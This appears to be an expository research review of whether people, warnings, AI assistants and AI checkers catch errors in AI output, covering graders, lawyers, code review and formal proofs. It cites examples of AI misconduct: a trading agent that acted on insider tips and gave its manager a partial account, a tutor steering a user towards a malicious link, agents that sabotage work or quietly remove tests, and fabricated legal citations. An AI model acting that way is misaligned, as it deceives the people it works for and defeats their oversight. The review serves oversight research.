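| Grade too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Grade too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Goulas and colleagues report that teachers left a gap 22% larger when an AI had supposedly given the harsh grade. This figure is adjusted for the teachers' characteristics; the raw averages in the table differ by 14%. The source made no significant difference for the lenient grade.

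The AI label changed the result by only 0.2 or 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. The suggested grade was three points away from the fair one, and teachers who were told it came from a colleague were still nearly 1.5 points off on average. Most of the gap therefore has little to do with AI. Teachers may be influenced by any suggested grade, or they may give credit for effort. The experiment had no group that graded the exercise without a suggestion, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

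The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. Goulas and colleagues think teachers let harsh AI grades stand because harshness made the AI seem competent. But in both versions, teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

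### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who cite cases that an AI made up are a clearer example of a failure to check. A database search would expose nearly every made-up case, so lawyers who file one almost always haven't checked, even though they risk a fine, a lost appeal and public embarrassment.

By mid-2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had recorded more than 1,400 cases in which courts dealt with AI errors over three years, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. He said the number had seemed to be growing exponentially until the previous autumn, then levelled off at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. At that pace, another year would add about as many cases as he had recorded in total.

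These figures can't be used to calculate a miss rate. The database includes people who represent themselves, and it covers only errors that a court noticed. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no false citations because a lawyer checked them, or how many false citations went unnoticed. The plateau could mean that lawyers have begun to check, that newer tools invent fewer cases, or that judges no longer write a decision about each false citation.

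Some lawyers repeat the mistake after a court has caught them. In April 2026, Alabama's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who must have had both a warning and a reason to care. He had promised not to cite invented cases again, but according to one justice, he then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

### Comparing the miss rates

| Source | People | How the errors arose | Could people check? | Misses |
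|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first study | 238 people with a chatbot | Hidden instructions to give wrong answers | Yes, with simple arithmetic | 80% when they consulted it; 42% of all questions it was set to get wrong |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 3,132 online participants in five experiments | Questions that the model fails | Only by looking elsewhere, which the researchers didn't record | No direct count; 87% to 92% of responses were wrong with AI and no stakes |
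| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | Wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 images | Yes, by reading the image | No direct count; 55% to 80% of ratings were wrong, depending on experience |
| NEJM Clinician | 44 physicians with AI training | Mistakes added to GPT-4o's suggestions | Partly, against the case description | No direct count; significantly lower scores |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | A grade three points too high or too low | Yes, from the marked answers | No direct count; average grades 1.4 to 1.9 points off |
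| Scientific American | Lawyers and people representing themselves | AI tools invented citations | Yes, with a database search | Unknown, because the database covers only errors that courts noticed |

Only the puzzle study gives a strict miss rate. In the film and mammogram studies, people who answered wrongly may have made a different error from the AI's, so those figures are upper limits on how often people accepted its wrong answers. In all the experiments, the AI was also wrong far more often than a good system would be, and the previous section's findings suggest that people might catch a smaller share of errors if they were rarer.

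People sometimes reject an AI's advice. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students read three ambiguous cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. For each case, they chose one diagnosis and then read an argument for the other, supposedly from ChatGPT. They changed their diagnosis only about 15% of the time, and gave the advice about half the weight that people in earlier research had given to advisers.

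The students had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas people solving puzzles with a chatbot could ask it before thinking. Answering first may make it easier to resist a wrong answer, but it isn't always enough. Scientific American also describes a simulated drone mission in which participants first decided whether images showed civilians or enemy fighters, mostly correctly. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants reversed their decision in most of the cases where it disagreed.

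### Whether warnings help

Kıyak and colleagues mainly wanted to test the effect of a notice saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The half of the students who saw it prominently displayed changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the other half. The students were already sceptical, so there was little room for a warning to make them more so. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. Because both diagnoses were plausible, following the advice wasn't necessarily a mistake.

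A warning can lower trust without making people better at rejecting errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which a warning reduced people's general trust in AI as a source of information but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims on their reasoning. That fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

A more encouraging result comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), in which 93% of people who were warned said after a classification task that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of people who weren't. This is weaker evidence than a higher catch rate would be, because people who have just been told that an AI makes mistakes may be more willing to say they saw some. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI erred didn't differ significantly.

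According to Scientific American, researchers at Boston University measured whether students checked ChatGPT's answers. They told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both kinds of task. Students who had heard the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some said the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline, left them less time to check.

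The warning about summaries had an advantage over ChatGPT's standing notice because it identified which outputs students should check. People usually don't have time to check every answer, and a notice that applies equally to all of them doesn't help them choose, nor did the system that was 90% confident in everything.

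## Whether AI assistance helps people catch AI errors

An AI system could give people more specific help than a general warning by pointing to a suspected fault, offering alternative answers or marking the parts it is unsure about. Leike's hope that people can keep supervising AI on hard tasks depends on this kind of help. But the assisting system may make the same mistake as the system it is checking, and people who trust it will then accept the error.

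### Help with judging AI behaviour

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions resemble overseeing AI. Some show a conversation and ask whether the assistant's last message is deceptive. Others ask whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, or which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. The rest include questions about facts, culture, reasoning and bias.

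Three people answered each question without AI help, and three others answered it with each of two kinds of help.

- *Top-N assistance* showed people up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that people wouldn't simply take its favourite.
- *Iterative subtask delegation* had Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and fill in the answers it was confident about. People could edit those answers and had to supply the rest. The model then split the question further or combined the answers for them to review.

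The researchers compared the most common answer among the three people with the answer the model gave on its own. *Opportunity* is the share of questions on which the people were right and the model was wrong. *Risk* is the share on which the model was right and the people were wrong.

Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions (the opportunity), and the reverse was true on 15.5% (the risk). Anyone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time, so people had a lot to contribute even though they were slightly less accurate than the model.

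When people were given candidate answers, their accuracy was 61.7%, close to what it was without them, because two large changes nearly cancelled out.

| Per 1,000 questions | People right, no help | People right, with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
| All questions | 625 | 617 |

People corrected 36.7% of Sonnet's errors without help and 20.6% with it. Where Sonnet was right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points with help. With subtask delegation, corrections of Gemini's errors also fell, from 36.2% to 21.8%. Accuracy on questions Gemini got right rose by 11.5 points, and overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%.

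The two kinds of help may still have affected people differently. If we count correcting a wrong answer from the model as a catch, and answering wrongly when the model was right as a false rejection, sensitivity falls from about 0.4 to 0.2 with candidate answers but stays between 0.4 and 0.5 with subtasks. By this measure, candidate answers made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, while subtasks mainly made them more willing to agree with the model. The calculation is rough because some questions had more than two possible answers, so people could disagree with a wrong model and still be wrong themselves.

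The overall result also depends on how often the model errs. If people responded at the same rates to a model that was wrong 5% of the time, candidate answers would raise their accuracy from about 74% to 80%, but uncorrected errors would also rise, from about 32 to 40 per 1,000 questions. A study of a more reliable model could find that candidate answers make people more accurate even though they correct fewer of the model's errors. Those people would be right even more often, 95% of the time, if they accepted every answer from the model.

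### How the help led people astray

In one case, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but hadn't acted directly on them. According to the answer key, the message wasn't deceptive, because it disclosed the role of the tips. All three people without help got this right. The three people who saw candidate answers, which included both "yes" and "no", all chose "yes", although they were less confident on average than the people without help.

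People often failed to choose the right answer even when it was on the screen. When Sonnet's favourite answer to a deception question was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time. The figure was 16% for questions about which reply a user preferred. Both kinds of question have two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. People couldn't see which answer the model favoured, so they must have found the rationale for that answer more persuasive or made the same mistake themselves.

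An AI's answers to subtasks can look like careful reasoning while repeating one opinion. When people compared two replies about writing for streaming audiences, Gemini's subtask answers favoured the wrong reply. All three people with this help chose that reply, and all three without it chose the correct one. On the culture questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work.

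AI assistance can also lead people to make errors that the model wouldn't have made. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was right, but people saw only its partial answers. The three people each started from a different suggested fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

People judging unsafe detailed plans for a household robot were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. They were more accurate on safe plans with help, but the type of error matters more than the total number of errors, because approving a dangerous plan usually does more harm than refusing a harmless one.

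The effect varied greatly by subject. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on the bias questions by more than 30 points, but candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions that called for web searches. Part of that drop comes from the design, because the Sonnet that supplied the candidates couldn't search the web, while the Sonnet in the comparison could.

### How far to trust the result

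Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons don't establish cause and effect. They recruited people for each condition separately and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Their budget allowed only one model for each kind of help, so they can't tell whether subtasks did better because of the method or because of Gemini.

The questions were also unusually hard for AI. The researchers accepted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, since people can't correct a model that makes no mistakes. Errors were therefore far more common than in most everyday use. The participants were online workers rather than experts.

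Most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on the culture questions initially came from a strict formatting rule, which discarded 25.8% of the answers from people without help but almost none from people with subtasks. The researchers noticed this and relaxed the rule.

The fall in corrections is nevertheless large and appears with both methods and both models. Differences between the groups could change its size, but only large differences could explain all of it.

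### Help where the model is unsure

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) shares several researchers with the study by Shi and colleagues. It gave people help only on questions where the AI's confidence in its answer was low, which is where human judgement should be most useful. People saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, each with an explanation. The results below cover 122 questions, of which the model alone got 37.7% right.

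| | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with two suggested answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

The gain of 5.3 points could easily be chance (p = 0.213), and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 13. Help didn't clearly lead people to correct more errors, but it didn't reduce corrections as it seemed to in the larger study. Scores may have had little room to fall, since people without help were right on fewer than one in five of the questions the model got wrong. The model was right on only 46 questions, but those questions account for about two-thirds of the overall gain.

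People adopted the model's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. Accuracy therefore understates how many errors people catch, both here and in the larger study. For example, a manager can recognize that a profit margin is wrong without knowing the right figure.

Xu and colleagues also tested subtasks, which raised accuracy from 45% to 55% on 20 factual questions, where people could look up each missing fact separately. Subtasks also raised accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5% on 16 questions about long stories. But the model had answered nearly all of those subtasks itself, and its accuracy on its own was also 62.5%, so this gain suggests that people agreed with the model rather than caught its errors.

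The subtask method got all 17 questions about deceptive assistants wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly steering a user towards a malicious link. The model split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, such as how to remove weeds, and none of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

This failure seems fixable. In the later study, Shi and colleagues instructed the model to explain how each subtask related to the original question. People judging records of AI agents' work were right 68.6% of the time with subtasks, compared with 56.0% without help. The two studies used different models, so the new instructions may not be the only reason for the improvement.

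### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and offered a simpler explanation. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. People did best when they sent none. This suggests that they answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

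That strategy can beat both the person alone and the model alone, even if the person has no skill at spotting bad answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model gets 60% right both on those 30 and on the other 70. Together they get 72 right (30 + 42), while the model alone gets 60. The person has corrected 12 of the model's 40 errors, but only on questions they could have answered without it.

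Now suppose a better model correctly answers every question the person can answer and gets only five of the other 70 wrong. The person accepts all five errors, so the pair is no more accurate than the model alone. Advice that works well with a weak model therefore doesn't help a person catch a strong model's errors, unless the person still knows the answer to something the model gets wrong.

The link between short conversations and right answers doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions could have caused both longer conversations and more wrong answers. On questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full, the reanalysis found no such link. Recchia and colleagues point out that the strategy would have been useless there, because people had no knowledge of their own to draw on.

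### Arguments for both answers

The same team then tried to rule this strategy out by choosing questions that few participants could answer alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in detail in a longer, earlier version of *Confirmation bias*. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. They guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. The model's answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

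People's accuracy rose from 55% before talking with the model to 71% afterward, still below the model's own 75%. They answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, or about 38%. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Deliberate questioning therefore corrected about one in five of the model's errors, but people lost more accuracy by rejecting its right answers.

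Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before the conversation began. They did better than the others on questions where the model was wrong, the clearest benefit of any method in the experiment, though this analysis was exploratory. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no reliable advantage in accuracy.

The arguments seem mainly to have made people less ready to follow the model. After the conversation, people who had read both arguments roughly tripled the odds they gave to the model's answer, while those who hadn't multiplied them by five. There was no clear sign that the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and people who had read them gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers. Showing both sides may still be worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer is much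 worse than rejecting a right one.

In its main experiment, the team gave people more time and let them check answers online. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers researched and judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions. Half also received questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research, but this guidance had no overall benefit. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong.

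That result fits poorly with the visibility view, because people had the time and tools that should have exposed the errors. People who have seen the suggested answer may look for support for it and stop once they find some. But the questions came from specialist subjects that the participants didn't know, and Recchia and colleagues say we can learn little from their results about more elaborate methods.

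### Critics that point to faults

A critic gives a person reasons to doubt an answer, instead of another answer to choose from. The best-known example is CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticize computer code (McAleese and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It found more bugs than human reviewers did. People who worked with it found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

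This is good evidence that assistance can help, because the researchers measured both how many faults people found and how many false alarms they raised. According to Shi and colleagues, the critic improved the work of individual people, but the pair did no better than the model alone. The people contributed mostly by removing false alarms, which is useful when each one takes up a programmer's time.

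Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and, as Recchia and colleagues report, found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The review covers overall accuracy, so a pair could be less accurate than the AI alone and still catch some of its errors.

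Suggested answers can sometimes help people catch errors, as a critique would. Xu and colleagues found six cases in which an AI's suggestion helped people judge a suspicious assistant. In all six, the assistant was acting maliciously, and the suggestion led people to look again at behaviour they would probably have dismissed as harmless. Six cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that AI help is most useful for catching errors when it warns people of a possible problem.

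*Debate* extends this idea by having two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. According to Shi and colleagues, it helps mainly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, such as the contents of a document. Using a single adviser is riskier. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which models argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, so their accuracy fell. This supports part of the disguise view, because stronger models defended wrong answers better. However, the researchers had assigned those answers, and the models' own mistakes may be less persuasive.

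### Showing uncertainty

A system could also show how likely each answer is to be wrong, so people can spend their time on the doubtful ones. How much this helps depends on discrimination, or how well the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Shi and colleagues measured how well models' stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Discrimination was 73% for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, where 50% is chance, which is useful but far from enough to find every error. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance on questions about deceptive behaviour. In a set of transcripts where agents might have been secretly sabotaging their work, the model was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining highly confident. People told to check only low-confidence answers would miss many of those errors.

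Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't solve this. In 39 cases involving unsafe tasks for the household robot, people were right and Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts. Accepting Sonnet's answer whenever all five attempts agreed would have discarded all 39 corrections.

Shi and colleagues also tried to use confidence to choose automatically between the human and the AI answer. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. AI assistance also made the choice harder. In the case of the trading agent, Sonnet's confidence was low enough for the rule to choose the human answer. That answer would have been right from people without help but wrong from people who had seen Sonnet's suggestions.

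How a system expresses doubt also matters. Shi and colleagues report that expressing it as a percentage often fails to improve reliance, while expressing it in words has worked better. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Such phrases can help only when the system has some sign that it may be wrong.

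### Deciding before seeing the answer

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's answer may help them keep thinking for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice, which they called *cognitive forcing*. These measures reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which may discourage companies from adopting them.

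An early decision helps only if the person has something to base it on. Participants in the GPT-3.5 experiment guessed before every conversation but were right only 55% of the time, and many then moved towards the model's answer. The 186 medical students who mostly kept their own diagnosis had more reason to trust their first judgement.

When people and the AI answer separately, their disagreements can also serve as a warning of possible errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people without help and Sonnet disagreed on at least 282 of every 1,000 questions, counting only those where one was right and the other wrong. Those questions include 127 of Sonnet's 347 errors. An organisation could send just the disagreements to an expert and have a chance to correct more than a third of Sonnet's errors, although it would first have to pay three people to answer every question. If people saw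 candidate answers before deciding, the same procedure would catch only about 71 of the errors.

Another option is to show people the evidence without the AI's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues (2026) in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict. This still saves people effort but gives them no verdict to copy. The model can still influence them if it selects the evidence, because it may choose evidence that supports a wrong conclusion.

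Shi and colleagues consider this promising, but they didn't test it on their own questions. They add that researchers should count the time such methods take. In their data, large increases in the time people spent didn't consistently make them more accurate.

### Models that report their own faults

In OpenAI's work on *confessions* (2025), the model answers and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. During training, the reward for this report depends only on its honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the score for the answer. Ordinary training on human approval may penalise such admissions.

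Confessions could help most with faults the model can detect, such as a skipped step, a test it quietly removed, or an answer to a problem it had internally registered as unsolvable. A truthful report would make these hidden failures visible.

A model can't report a mistake it doesn't recognise. On some graduate-level science questions in the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with 90% to 100% confidence and still reached a wrong final answer. An honest report on such an answer would mention no problems, and could make the error more convincing. Evidence that the reports are honest also doesn't show how many more errors people catch with them, since users have to read the reports and may start to ignore them if most mention no problems.

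### Whether AI checkers share the errors

A second model could check the work instead of a person. It would cost less and avoid errors caused by boredom, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first model. Shi and colleagues measured this with a correlation that is 0 if two sources err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. It was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between the models and people working without help.

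In their accuracy figures, Gemini was wrong on about 76% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while people were wrong on about 63%. People therefore corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were slightly less accurate overall. This held on seven of the eight datasets.

Shared errors matter even when both models are very accurate. Suppose a model and its checker each err on 5% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of questions. With a correlation of 0.60, both would be wrong on about 3.1%, so the checker would also be wrong on more than three-fifths of the questions the model got wrong.

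These correlations probably overstate the problem for a dedicated checker. They come from models answering questions independently, and a model may find a flaw in a finished answer even if it couldn't have answered correctly itself. Mistakes in the answer keys also inflate the correlations, because two models that give the same right answer both count as wrong. The keys had to be at least 90% accurate, so they could still contain some errors.

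*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Its measure of similarity allows for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. The paper also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. If the trend towards similar mistakes continues, switching to a different leading model as the checker will catch fewer of the remaining errors than the models' accuracy suggests.

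People still notice some things that models miss. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were better at recognising when an assistant was manipulating someone into giving up a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links. In the later study, Sonnet wrongly called 31 of the trading agent's reports deceptive that people correctly judged honest, and people made the opposite mistake only twice.

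AI help can erase this advantage. After seeing Sonnet's candidate answers, people were wrong on about 79% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, and Gemini was wrong on roughly the same share. Three people with Sonnet's help were therefore no better a check on its errors than a second model.

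## Whether people catch errors in long work by AI agents

In most experiments so far, people judged one answer at a time and could read all of it. An AI agent may instead deliver a codebase, a data analysis or a long proof after hours of work that nobody watched. The person who asked for it sees the result and the agent's summary, and reading everything else might take more time than the agent saved them.

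Trying out the result may not reveal a fault either. A *silent defect* is a fault in finished work that causes no visible failure unless someone tests for it. Suppose an agent writes a program that calculates what each gym member owes but ignores refunds. The program correctly gives $50 for a member with a single $50 charge. The fault shows only if someone adds a $50 refund and the total stays at $50 instead of falling to zero.

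### Where people's checks failed

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted a refund defect like this one and five other silent defects in a coding agent's work. Each of 36 people used the agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered one correct program, one that visibly failed and one with a silent defect. Participants could move on only after the program passed a set of automatic checks, and the programs with silent defects passed. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functionality.

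The researchers recorded an outcome for 71 silent-defect cases.

| Where the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in generic ways | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants nearly always did more than the required checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, neither of which would necessarily expose the refund defect. The program had to distinguish approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. Even a sensible test, such as one with a cancelled charge, could miss the defect because the faulty version handled cancellations correctly.

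Participants checked 65 of the 71 defects (92%) and recognised 32 of those 65 (49%), so they caught 45% of all the defects. Reminding people to check would have helped with at most the six defects they didn't check. They missed another 33 even though they checked them.

Participants seldom suspected that a defect remained. In 34 of the 43 cases where one did, they rated their confidence that the program met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where the defect remained and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it. Part of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that participants would have caught more defects if they had spent longer.

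The results also depended on the defect. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases, but in only 1 of 12 cases did they fix a scheduling program that merged two classes when one ended exactly as the next began. Programming skill helped, although the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

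### What improved in the second round

After the first round, participants learned how their three programs had done. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28%. They were no more likely to go beyond the required checks (about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second), but their targeted checks produced revealing evidence more often (in 20 of 35 cases, up from 15 of 36). They also recognised the defect more often when they had that evidence (in 19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15).

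After allowing for differences between tasks, the researchers found statistically significant improvements in recognising and fixing defects, but the increase in revealing evidence was not significant (p = 0.078).

Every participant got feedback, so the improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice. Both rounds also presented the correct, silently faulty and visibly faulty programs in the same order, so someone who learned that their second program had failed could have guessed that the second one in the next round would be faulty too. Outside the laboratory, people seldom find out about a silent defect within the hour.

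A visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. That fits the rarity view, but the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Two-thirds of the agent's programs in this experiment were faulty, so if people do relax after correct work, they might catch fewer defects from an agent that seldom fails.

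### Code review when output doubles

At software companies, a developer proposes a change to the codebase by submitting a *pull request*, which a colleague can check for faulty code before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this process at a mid-sized software company that wanted to double its output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the number of merged pull requests per engineer had roughly doubled, and AI had written about 90% of them.

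| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, but developers merged about the same share of them, and the share that were *reverts* (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

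These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't show whether silent defects increased. A developer reverts a change only after someone has noticed a problem, so

share of changes reverted = defect rate × share of defects noticed × share of noticed defects reverted

Suppose 4% of changes are defective, and people notice half of the defects and revert half of those they notice. They then revert 1% of all changes. If the defect rate doubles to 8% and the share noticed falls to 25%, they still revert 1%, but unnoticed defects rise from 2% of changes to 6%. If output also doubles, the number of unnoticed defects is six times as high.

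He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss unreported defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while pull requests overall rose 1.8-fold. The new code may have had more bugs, or AI may have made old ones easier to fix. The researchers had no records that would distinguish the two explanations.

The data show no sign that reviewers were more lenient with AI-written code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, the AI-written ones were as likely as the others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing. The decline in review affected everyone's code. Conditions at the company were unusually favourable, with no limits on spending for AI tools and many new projects, so results may differ elsewhere.

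Public software projects offer weaker evidence, because a volunteer can read a change without leaving a record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), however, reports that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than those from people. But agents can write comments too, and they wrote 72% of the review comments in the first paper's dataset.

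Comments and corrections also don't always concern errors. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) examined 172 occasions when first-year software students reported stepping in to deal with a flaw in AI output. In 74%, the output didn't suit the task, for example by being too generic or outside the project's scope. Only 17% involved something incorrect. The students could report only the flaws they noticed, so the low figure may mean that errors were uncommon or that they were harder to see.

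### Experts who rejected AI research

People who know a subject thoroughly can recognise flawed work even when it looks finished. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and wrote up their results, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both write-ups. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

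This counts against a strong form of the disguise view, in which polished work from a leading model would fool even specialists. The evidence covers only two papers, though, and these reviewers had already worked on the same questions. A manager who commissions an analysis from an agent rarely has a colleague who has just done the same analysis. One serious fault is also enough to reject a paper, so the verdicts don't show that the reviewers found every error. To learn why the agents failed, Kirgis and colleagues went through the complete records of their work, which few users would read in full, and found that the agents had violated instructions.

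### What tests and formal proofs can expose

Software tests can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, then 100 randomly chosen tests will miss it about 90% of the time. A single test that targets the fault will find it, but the person has to know what to test for, which was the main difficulty for participants in the coding experiment.

Some of them asked the agent to write the tests. That saves effort, but an agent that has misunderstood how refunds work may write a test with the same misunderstanding, and the faulty program will pass. AI critics can similarly share a model's errors. Tests can also reject correct code, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified found.

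A formal proof covers every case at once. Mathematicians can write one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. If a step turns a minus sign into a plus without justification, the check fails, even if the accompanying paper is convincing.

As with proofs about software, though, the statement someone entered may not be the one they meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about all whole numbers between 3 and 5, but the Lean version mistakenly refers to numbers greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so the statement is true whatever it claims about them, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Real mistakes can be much harder to spot. For instance, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a familiar-looking formula may mean something unexpected.

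Someone still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with what the paper claims. This is usually far less work than checking the whole proof, but it takes a person who knows both Lean and the subject.

A formal proof can also fail to match the paper it accompanies. In a prominent case from September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI said its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the result is probably sound, but the Lean check doesn't verify the argument in the paper.

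### Errors in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

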